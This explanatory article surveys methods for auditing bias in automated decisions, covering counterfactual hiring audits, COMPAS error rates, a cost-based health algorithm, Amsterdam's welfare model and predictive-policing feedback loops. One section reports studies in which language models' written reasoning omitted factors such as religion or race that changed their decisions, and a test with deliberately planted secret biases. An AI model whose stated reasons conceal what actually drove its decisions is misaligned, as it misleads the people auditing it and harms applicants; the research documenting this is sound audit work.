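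Popoola and Sheppard use their matched pairs to look for a bias that equal outcomes can conceal. Two similar applicants may both get a loan, but one mainly because of her credit score and the other mainly because of his employment history. The researchers found substantial differences of this kind in models that had passed tests of equal outcomes, and they consider such differences disparate treatment under American lending law. That conclusion seems too strong, because a model that applies identical weights to everyone will still add more for income to the score of whichever applicant earns more, and matched applicants can differ a good deal on features that the matching ignores.

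### Auditing one hiring decision

Rejected applicants usually want to know whether bias affected their own case, which an impact ratio cannot show. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, August 2026) proposes a method for checking individual decisions. The auditor lists the protected attributes and their proxies, sets them to the values of the favoured group, and has the hiring system score the application again. If the decision changes, a person reviews it. The auditor needs two scores for each applicant and no access to the system's internals.

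Barach could not get access to commercial hiring systems, so he trained a model on American census data to predict high incomes and treated a favourable prediction as a decision to advance the applicant. One rejected applicant's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 after the reset. The explanation attributes 9.8 points of the increase to sex, 7.2 to age and 4.5 to race, a total of 21.5 points, or little more than half of the increase. Barach calculates these contributions separately, using a simplified linear model, which may account for the shortfall. The second score is therefore better evidence than the itemised reasons.

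The reset changed 8% of all decisions, but only 0.9% were rejections that became acceptances. The rest were acceptances that became rejections, which is odd because giving everybody the favoured group's attributes should not lower anyone's score. One possible reason is that the audit counted people over 40 as disadvantaged, although older people may well have the advantage in income data. An auditor should check which group a model favours before choosing the values for the reset.

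The method's main limitation is that it checks only the proxies on its list. In this experiment the list contained sex, race and age group themselves, so the audit tested for explicit bias. When Barach corrected every flagged decision, the women's impact ratio rose from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below the four-fifths threshold. He attributes the remaining disparity to features such as education and working hours, which he had classified as merit but correlate with the protected attributes. If an auditor left women's football teams off the list, this audit would not detect that the warehouse model marked down applicants who mentioned one.

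### Influences that a model's reasoning leaves out

A language model can respond to anything in an application, so nobody can list all the relevant features in advance. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and an auditor might hope to find any bias there. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this reasoning mentions the factors that change a model's decisions.

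Their procedure is automatic. One language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests factors that might sway a biased person, such as the applicant's name or tone. A second model writes two versions of each application, with and without the factor, and a third discards factors whose versions also differ in other ways. The model under audit then decides on both versions. They start with about 200 applications and double the number at each stage, dropping factors that are unlikely to show an effect. They use McNemar's test, as Gao and colleagues did for names, and correct for the number of factors tested.

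A factor that changes decisions counts as unstated if the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision reversed. Merely repeating a fact from the application does not count as citing it. The 30% cut-off is arbitrary, but only 8% of the factors had rates between 20% and 40%, so moving it within that range would reclassify few of them.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but its stated reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed with the applicant's religion. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the reasoning described the applicant's debts as too high in one version and as outweighed by good credit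 in the other. In another pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564, and the model refused the loan on suspicion of fraud when he was described as Caucasian but approved it, citing his strong income, when he was described as African American.

This is another result whose label depends on the definition. It is implicit bias by the psychological definition and explicit bias by the tabular one. Written reasoning can therefore reveal explicit bias when a model cites the attribute, but a model that doesn't cite it may still be explicitly biased.

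Grok 4.1 Fast shows the opposite pattern. It often discussed applicants' backgrounds, and in admissions it counted them in an applicant's favour for adding "diversity value". The audit found no unstated influences in its admissions decisions, but those decisions were not necessarily neutral. An auditor who looked only for unstated influences would rate the model that was most open about its reasons as the fairest. This approach can also exclude large effects. In one hiring test, good English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 percentage points, but the effect did not count as unstated because the model cited good English in 79% of its responses.

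Earlier audits had not listed some of the factors. Fluency in Spanish raised QwQ-32B's acceptance rate by 4 points for a technology job that did not require it. Formal language and error-free English raised loan approvals by 3.3 to 4.8 points in two Gemma models. To test whether the Spanish effect was about languages or ethnicity, Arcuschin and colleagues tried four languages on four other models, with 200 applications for each combination. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 points, and French and German by 2 points at most. Mandarin raised it by 5.5 points in one model and by 2.5 or less in the others. This suggests that perceived ethnicity plays a part, but none of these differences passed the full procedure, which corrects for multiple tests.

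Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic influence a "bias", whether or not it is unfair. An employer with Spanish-speaking customers has a good reason to prefer applicants who speak Spanish. A lender has a less obvious reason to consider grammar when applicants' finances are the same, and penalizing mistakes in English could mostly affect immigrants. The procedure can find these influences, but someone who knows the job or the loan has to judge whether they are fair.

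The researchers also tested their procedure on biases they had planted by instructing a Gemma model to favour or penalise applicants on 20 factors, sometimes secretly and sometimes openly. The procedure found 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. Few methods of auditing for discrimination have passed a test like this. However, the test does not cover influences that the first model fails to suggest.

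QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason, had as many unstated influences on its loan decisions as an ordinary model built on the same base. Each had three, although the influences were not all the same.

### Finding and altering race and sex inside a model

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that models in a hiring test also did not mention race or sex, and then altered the models' internal calculations. The models showed almost no bias when given simple prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompts kept that instruction but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

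The gaps were hard to predict. When the prompt described Meta's culture and allowed only a yes or no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the researchers also told them to be highly selective. Removing the description's praise of diversity made little difference. In a separate test, changing the candidate's race or sex reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never mentioned either attribute.

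To alter a model internally, the researchers used its activations, the lists of numbers it calculates at each layer for each piece of text. They ran the model on texts about Black and white people and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after rescaling, gives a direction that corresponds to race. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

Any activation has a position along this direction. Suppose the average position is 6 for texts about Black people and 2 for texts about white people, so that the midpoint is 4. If an application's position is 5.5, the researchers move it to the midpoint:

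new activation = old activation − (5.5 − 4) × direction.

They do this at every layer and for every piece of text, so the model always calculates as if the application were halfway between the groups. The edit leaves everything at right angles to the direction unchanged. In the four models they edited, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and were always below 2.5 points.

The intervention lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. The researchers had first tried removing the directions completely, but this left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

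The edit also helped to identify a cause. Karvonen and Marks took résumés without names and added membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. The models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. A paired test can't show whether this was because of race or something else about the colleges, such as prestige. But the edit removed most of the effect, even though the researchers had derived it from texts that did not involve these colleges. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race and using it, but it isn't conclusive, because the names in those texts may also have suggested social class, and the direction could include both.

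Other studies of model internals are harder to interpret. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identifies a direction for expertise and reports that pushing a model along it changes hiring decisions. It concludes that behavioural tests often underestimate the distinctions a model makes internally. But a model can represent a distinction without using it in a decision, and pushing a model artificially shows only that its decisions can respond to the change. Karvonen and Marks provide stronger evidence that a representation caused a gap, because they removed the representation and an existing gap shrank.

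Different methods of examining a model's internals can also give conflicting results. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) reports that altering demographic information inside a model changed its mortgage decisions. In the same study, sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, revealed no feature for race, possibly because the information was spread across many features. An auditor who used only the autoencoders could have wrongly concluded that race played no part.

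None of these edits would remove systemic bias, such as the warehouse model's reliance on shift leadership, because they leave the applicants' records unchanged.

The practical obstacle to editing a model's internals is access, because an auditor needs the developer's cooperation to edit a closed model. Karvonen and Marks could test GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini by prompting them, but they edited only models with downloadable weights.

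## Records of deployed systems: error rates, labels and outcomes

An outcome audit can detect systemic bias because it uses a deployed system's records of real people, who differ in all the ways that a paired test holds fixed. But the auditor has to choose which rates to compare, and has to rely on police officers, doctors or investigators to record what happened after the system scored someone.

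### COMPAS and its two kinds of error

COMPAS scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending, using their answers to a questionnaire. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Journalists at ProPublica audited the tool in 2016 and described their method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them with court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted defendants as reoffenders if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, and treated any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

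| Outcome and score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |

COMPAS's false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who got a higher score, was 805 ÷ (990 + 805), or 45%, for Black defendants and 349 ÷ (1,139 + 349), or 23%, for white defendants. Its false negative rate, the share of reoffenders who got a low score, was 28% for Black defendants and 48% for white defendants. COMPAS therefore overestimated risk more often for Black defendants and underestimated it more often for white defendants.

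Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, rejected the charge of racial bias in its *Response to ProPublica*. It found that 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants with higher scores (63%) had reoffended, as had 505 of 854 white defendants with higher scores (59%), so a higher score meant roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. ProPublica replied that the tool looks very different to defendants it wrongly classifies as future criminals.

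### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gap ProPublica found follows from the equality that Northpointe defended. In any group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the false negative rate. p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of high-scoring people who reoffend.

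The formula follows from the definitions of these rates. The reoffenders whom the tool correctly flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group, and for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of the group. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share that does not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 30%. In the group with the higher base rate, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Since 60% of its flags are correct, it also flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 40%. In the other group, 300 people reoffend and the tool flags 180 of them, along with 120 of the 700 who do not, a false positive rate of 17%. Flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the tool misses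 the same share of reoffenders in both, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate.

In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When base rates differ, no imperfect tool can equalise the PPV and both error rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A score is calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. A calibrated score generally cannot also have the same average for reoffenders in both groups and the same average for non-reoffenders in both groups.

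A developer can still choose which measure to let differ between groups. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept the same PPV for both groups and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants, it would miss around 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She preferred, at least in some cases, to let the PPVs differ, because even a small difference between them makes it possible to bring the error rates much closer together. A developer could do this by using a different cut-off for each race, but that would be explicit bias.

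Neither side's figures show which kind of bias is involved. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher score were about 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. Her data did not include the answers to the questionnaire, so those answers could explain the remaining gap, even though it looks like a direct effect of race.

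The equal PPVs don't settle the matter in Northpointe's favour either. Chouldechova showed that if courts punish people with high scores more severely, people who would never have reoffended will on average receive harsher penalties in the group with the higher base rate. Both sides also measured arrests rather than crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If white offenders escaped arrest more often than Black offenders, the records understate reoffending more for white defendants, and the same score did not correspond to the same rate of reoffending in both groups.

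ProPublica also mistakenly dropped people it had followed for less than two years only if they had not reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculates that this raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake also raised the PPVs, which depend on the mix of reoffenders and non-reoffenders. The false positive and false negative rates barely changed, because each is calculated from only one of those groups, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

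### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

By 2019, researchers assumed that an audit could not satisfy every fairness measure. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues chose theirs to suit the system's purpose in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. At the hospital they studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile. Since the programme was for people with complex health needs, they asked whether Black and white patients with the same score were equally ill.

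In records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia at the same score.

The algorithm did not use race. The disparity came from its label, the outcome that developers trained it to predict, which was each patient's medical costs in the following year. Sicker people generally cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so cost understated their need. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them.

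If a white patient costs $10,000 a year and an equally ill Black patient costs $8,200, a model that predicts cost perfectly will give the Black patient a lower score. An accuracy check would not reveal this as a problem, because it compares predictions with the label, in this case cost. The algorithm did well on such a check. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. The researchers could see the bias only because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results, which let them use health as the reference qualification.

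To test whether the label was responsible, they trained three new models in the same way, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Outcome the model predicted | Black share of top patients | Top patients' share of all costs | Top patients' share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
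| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. It also made the model worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to an insurer that runs the programme partly to save money. Using avoidable cost as the label is an attractive compromise because the programme works mainly by preventing emergencies.

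Obermeyer and colleagues also estimate that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of automatic entrants from 17.7% to 46.5%. They simulated this by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The simulation used illnesses that the patients turned out to have, which no model could know in advance, so the 26.7% is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

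Doctors had the final decision on most patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each level of the score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, the Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than the white patients. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose company Optum had made the algorithm, to stop using it or show there was no problem, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). UnitedHealth defended the product.

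The new label includes a chronic illness only after a doctor diagnoses it, so patients who see doctors less often may look healthier than they are. If that applies to Black patients, the true gap in illness was larger than 26.3%, and a model trained on diagnoses would still underestimate their needs.

### Amsterdam's welfare model and the people nobody investigated

Few public bodies have tested a model for bias as thoroughly as Amsterdam tested Smart Check, which it designed to choose which welfare applications to investigate. The Dutch had reason to be careful because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam hoped to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a larger share of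 those it investigated, and treat groups more fairly than its caseworkers did.

Journalists published an investigation of Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, in June 2025, after the city gave them the model's code and test results. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts the project. Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. It left out sex, nationality and age, and avoided obvious proxies such as postcodes.

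The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, so the data included outcomes only for people caseworkers had already found suspicious. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It is common in outcome audits because a lender learns about repayment only from people who got a loan, and an employer learns about performance only from people it hired.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 100 in each group have made a serious mistake in their application. Caseworkers investigate 400 people in group A, often on weak suspicion, and find 80 mistakes. They investigate 100 people in group B, only on strong suspicion, and find 50. The records then show mistakes in 20% of group A's investigations and 50% of group B's, though both groups made mistakes at the same rate. A model trained on these records could learn to treat membership of group B, or a proxy for it,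 as a sign of risk. An auditor with the same records could not calculate a false negative rate, because the records omit the 20 mistakes in group A and 50 in group B that the caseworkers missed.

COMPAS has a version of the same problem. Broward County used the scores to decide whom to detain, and a defendant in jail has little chance to commit the crime the score predicted. ProPublica excluded time in jail from some of its analyses, but that cannot show what detained defendants would have done if released. The most reliable remedy is to check a random sample of the people the system did not select. This is easy to do with welfare applications, but a court can't reasonably release dangerous defendants at random.

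Amsterdam's labels also depended on staff judgements about whether an application had been worth investigating, which the city admitted were partly subjective. An applicant counted as "wrongly flagged" if an investigator saw no need for an investigation. If investigators were stricter with some groups, their judgements would still count as correct, and the audit could undercount wrongly flagged applicants in those groups.

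### Measuring wrong flags before the pilot

Before putting the model into use, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators then rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports had the city calculate several measures for the original model, including these four.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
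|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not need investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures were worse for non-Dutch applicants, and the last was worse for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data needed investigating. Under Chouldechova's formula, this difference means that the measures could not all be equal for the two groups.

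Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. An auditor can calculate this measure from the flagged cases and the size of each group, without knowing which unflagged applicants had made mistakes. But it can make a disparity look small. If 90 of 100 applicants in a group need investigating and the model flags all 100, it has wrongly flagged only 10% of the group, even though its false positive rate is 100% because it flagged everyone who didn't need investigating. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged according to the city's measure, but 70% more likely according to the false positive rate.

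Applicants with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found they had the opposite bias. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Why success rates do not reveal the threshold

Smart Check flagged everyone with a score above 0.56, whatever their nationality. The false discovery rates in the table show that it was wrong more often when it flagged Dutch applicants, but this doesn't mean it flagged them on weaker evidence. Auditors of police searches and lending have often made that inference.

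A single threshold can produce different success rates for different groups. Suppose an agency investigates everyone whose risk of a serious mistake is at least 50%. In group A, half of the people above the threshold have a risk of 60% and half have a risk of 90%, so 75% of the investigations find a mistake. In group B, everyone above the threshold has a risk of 60%, so 60% of the investigations find one. The agency applied the same threshold to both groups, but the rates differ because a larger share of the people investigated in group A were far above it.

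Equal success rates can also hide unequal standards. Suppose the agency now investigates members of group B once their risk reaches 40%, but still requires 50% for group A. If group B's cases are split evenly between risks of 40% and 90%, and group A's between 60% and 70%, the success rate is 65% in both groups. An auditor who compared only the success rates would find nothing wrong, although the agency investigates people in group B with a 40% risk and would not investigate people in group A with the same risk.

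The threshold determines what happens to people at the margin, but an average also includes people far from the margin. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. The false positive rates for COMPAS have this problem too, because a group with more high-risk members will usually have a higher false positive rate even when every defendant faces the same threshold.

Auditors can get around this with an algorithm's records, but usually not with records of human decisions. A police officer does not write down how suspicious a driver seemed, but a model stores its scores, so an auditor can compare people from different groups who scored just above the cut-off. If people in one group turn out to need investigating less often than people in another group with the same score, using the same cut-off for both holds them to different standards. Obermeyer and colleagues did something similar when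 they compared patients with risk scores at the 97th percentile. The auditor needs enough people near the cut-off and a trustworthy record of what happened to them.

### What reweighting changed and what the pilot found

Amsterdam tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Among applicants who had needed investigating, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. It did the reverse for applicants who had not needed investigating. Suppose the data contained 100 applicants from each group, and 60 of the non-Western and 40 of the Western applicants had needed investigating. Giving each of the 60 a weight of 0.83 and each of the 40 a weight of 1.25 makes both groups contribute about 50 cases. Once the remaining applicants are reweighted in the same way, nationality no longer predicts the label.

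The reweighting worked on the earlier applications, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrong flags. But Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined, grew after the reweighting.

The theorems show that the measures cannot all be equal across groups when base rates differ, but a poor model can still improve on several at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in treating it as mathematically guaranteed that reducing bias by one measure increases it by another. The theorems also don't imply that helping migrants must harm parents. That happened in Amsterdam, but it depended on the data and the method of correction.

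The city then used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. The model also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at its main task, finding applications that needed investigation.

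There were probably too many investigations because the cut-off suited the training data but was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not claim to know the cause.

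Chance may have contributed to the gap. If the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and the model had wrongly flagged 100 of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean 122 wrongly flagged women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. If the same 22% difference came from several times as many wrong flags, chance would be a much less likely explanation. An auditor should therefore report the number of people behind each percentage.

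In *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an interview in Eindhoven University of Technology's newspaper, Cursor, the university researcher Hilde Weerts says that one can only really determine discrimination by algorithms of this kind after it has occurred. Amsterdam's experience supports her, since the city had tested Smart Check on its own recent applications and still did not foresee what would happen a year or two later. The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use but still contains the claim that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

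European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records with the journalists, so they designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that this required trust and that the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, but it found no sign that anyone had altered the figures. The arrangement could work for other public bodies, but only if they are as willing as Amsterdam to publish embarrassing results.

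In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The project's manager wanted perhaps another year to improve the model, but he conceded that the city could not rule out that it discriminated. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. A council that represents benefit recipients had opposed the experiment from the start. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

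After stopping the model, the city returned applications to its caseworkers. This did not remove the bias, because the city's own analysis had found that caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the groups the model wrongly flagged more often in the pilot. It is impossible to tell which process was fairer during the pilot because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no caseworker decisions to compare with the model's.

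## Evidence across chains of decisions and shared systems

In the worked example, group B has fewer unbroken work histories than group A. Suppose this is because other employers, using their own screening tools, turned down more of group B's members in earlier years. A paired test of the current tool can't detect this. An outcome audit can measure the resulting disparity if the auditor has a good measure of ability, but it doesn't show where the disparity began. To trace its origin, an auditor has to study at least two decisions and the effect of the first on the second.

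### The iterated audit

An iterated audit measures the direct effect at each of two successive decisions and how much the outcome of the first changes the second, because adding up the direct effects isn't enough. Bohren and colleagues use internships as an example. Slight discrimination in awarding internships can do great harm if employers hardly ever hire anyone without one, while severe discrimination may do little harm if employers know about it and give internships less weight.

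In their first field experiment, the researchers sent fictitious applications to car-industry firms, the sector in which Kline and colleagues had found the largest racial gap. The applications had distinctively white or Black names and listed either no work experience or one previous job. The October 2024 manuscript gives these callback rates:

| Experience | White names | Black names | Gap (points) |
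|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 |

An auditor who tested only experienced applicants would report a gap of four points. But Black applicants also find it harder to get the first job. To estimate how much harder, the researchers counted local openings, with a median of eight, and asked 107 hiring managers how often a callback leads to an offer. The answer was 55% for applicants without experience and 71% for those with it. If eight employers decide independently, the share of inexperienced applicants who get at least one offer is

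White names: 1 − (1 − 0.256 × 0.55)⁸ = 70%

Black names: 1 − (1 − 0.132 × 0.55)⁸ = 45%

Bohren and colleagues estimate that with the median number of openings, total discrimination in the second round of hiring is nearly double direct discrimination alone. Systemic discrimination matters less when openings are very scarce, because few people of either race get experience, and when openings are plentiful, because nearly everyone does.

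The "nearly half" figure depends on the choice of weighting described earlier. A rough calculation, assuming eight openings in the second round too, gives a total gap of about 20 percentage points in the chance of getting an offer. Missing experience accounts for nine of those points (46%) at the rates employers applied to Black applicants, but only four (20%) at the rates they applied to white applicants. Experience roughly doubled callbacks for Black applicants but raised them by only a fifth for white applicants, so lacking it accounts for more of the gap when the rates for Black applicants are used. The researchers chose these firms because they discriminated heavily, so the figures don't describe a typical employer.

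The second experiment examined the wording of recommendation letters, an earlier decision that is harder to summarise. The researchers gave a language model identical résumés for science and technology jobs under men's and women's names and had it write the letters. The model wrote that one man had "independently spearheaded" projects and that one woman had "reliably developed and maintained" software. The researchers then assembled three sets of applications with the same résumés.

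| Set | Name on the application | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | Man's | Written for a man |
| B | Woman's | Written for a man, with the name and pronouns changed |
| C | Woman's | Written for a woman |

The difference between A and B is the direct part, since only the name and pronouns change. The difference between B and C is the systemic part, since both have women's names and only the wording differs. The difference between A and C is the total. The researchers had 296 hiring managers each rate four candidates and estimate their pay. As percentages of a standard deviation, the gaps in men's favour were:

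Likelihood of hiring: 28.6 total = 2.0 direct + 26.6 systemic

Pay: 31.4 total = −11.3 direct + 42.7 systemic

Neither direct effect was statistically significant, so an ordinary paired test, which compares only sets A and B, would have found no discrimination. But managers estimated 21% higher pay for the men in set A than for the women in set C.

The experiment doesn't show which words made the difference. The researchers scored the letters for language about ability, leadership and independence, and these scores explained almost none of the gap. An auditor who searched the letters for familiar stereotypes could easily have concluded that they were harmless. A language model wrote the letters, so the size of the effect may be different for letters written by human referees, but the result is relevant to referees who have a model write their letters. An auditor could also submit the same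 three sets of letters to an AI screening tool instead of the managers.

Telling decision-makers about an earlier bias may not be enough to correct it. Chicago Booth's *We've Been Underestimating Discrimination* describes a study from an earlier version of the research, which used different experiments. Hiring managers in that study learned that some Black applicants had less work experience because of past discrimination, but the managers still hired those applicants at significantly lower rates.

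### Feedback loops in predictive policing

A system can also distort its own future data. Predictive policing software uses crime records to recommend where police should patrol, but police discover more crime where they patrol more.

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past patrols concentrated on the north, so the records list 60 crimes there and 40 in the south. The software divides the next 100 patrols in the same proportion, and each patrol discovers one crime. The records now list 120 and 80, so the north still has 60% of recorded crime, but twice as much data appears to support the mistaken belief that it has more crime. If the software had sent every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, the records would list 160 and 40.

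Kristian Lum and William Isaac, in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), ran a published policing algorithm on records of drug crime in Oakland, California. Survey estimates suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the records were concentrated in a few mostly non-white, poorer areas. The algorithm would have sent police back to those areas. When the researchers simulated police finding additional crime in the targeted areas, the algorithm predicted even more crime there.

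In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) showed mathematically that if patrols follow discovered crime, a district with only slightly more crime than another can end up with nearly all the patrols. Including crimes that residents report weakens this feedback loop but doesn't necessarily stop it. They propose giving less weight to crimes discovered in places where the software often sends police, since those discoveries are partly a result of where it sent them.

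These studies show that a loop can happen, but not that one has happened in a particular city. The Oakland study used real records but hypothetical patrols. The best-known field evidence is a randomised trial in Los Angeles that Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler reported in 2018. Officers received an algorithm's predictions on some days and human analysts' predictions on others, and the racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly. This is evidence that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts in that respect. It doesn't rule out a loop, because the analysts also worked from police records and could have had the same bias. The trial also concerned burglary and car crime, which victims often report, so it provides little evidence about drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves.

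A hiring tool has a similar problem if its owner retrains it on the performance of people it let through. Sarah Bana, a researcher at Chapman University, told HR Dive that employers should regularly let a random subset of applicants past the first stage and see how they fare. Like checking a random sample of unflagged welfare applications, this interrupts the feedback loop as well as measuring it.

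### Many employers, one model

Applicants can also face the same bias repeatedly because several employers use the same tool. With its penalty, the tool in the worked example passes 54% of group A and 41% of group B. Suppose everyone applies to five employers with those pass rates.

| Arrangement | Group A refused by all five | Group B refused by all five |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent decisions | 0.46⁵ = 2% | 0.59⁵ = 7% |
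| One shared tool that always gives the same answer | 46% | 59% |

Each employer's impact ratio is 0.76 under either arrangement, so an auditor who examines one employer at a time can't tell which is in use. The average applicant from group B passes about two of the five screens either way, but with the shared tool, 41% of the group pass all five and the rest pass none. Sharing the tool widens the gap between the groups' rates of failing all five screens from five percentage points to 13. It also harms group A, whose rate rises by a larger factor than group B's.

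The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that this kind of exclusion is a wrong in itself. One employer's arbitrary criterion does limited damage because applicants can go elsewhere. If the same criterion applies across a whole field, some people lose access to the field for no good reason, whether or not they belong to a protected group.

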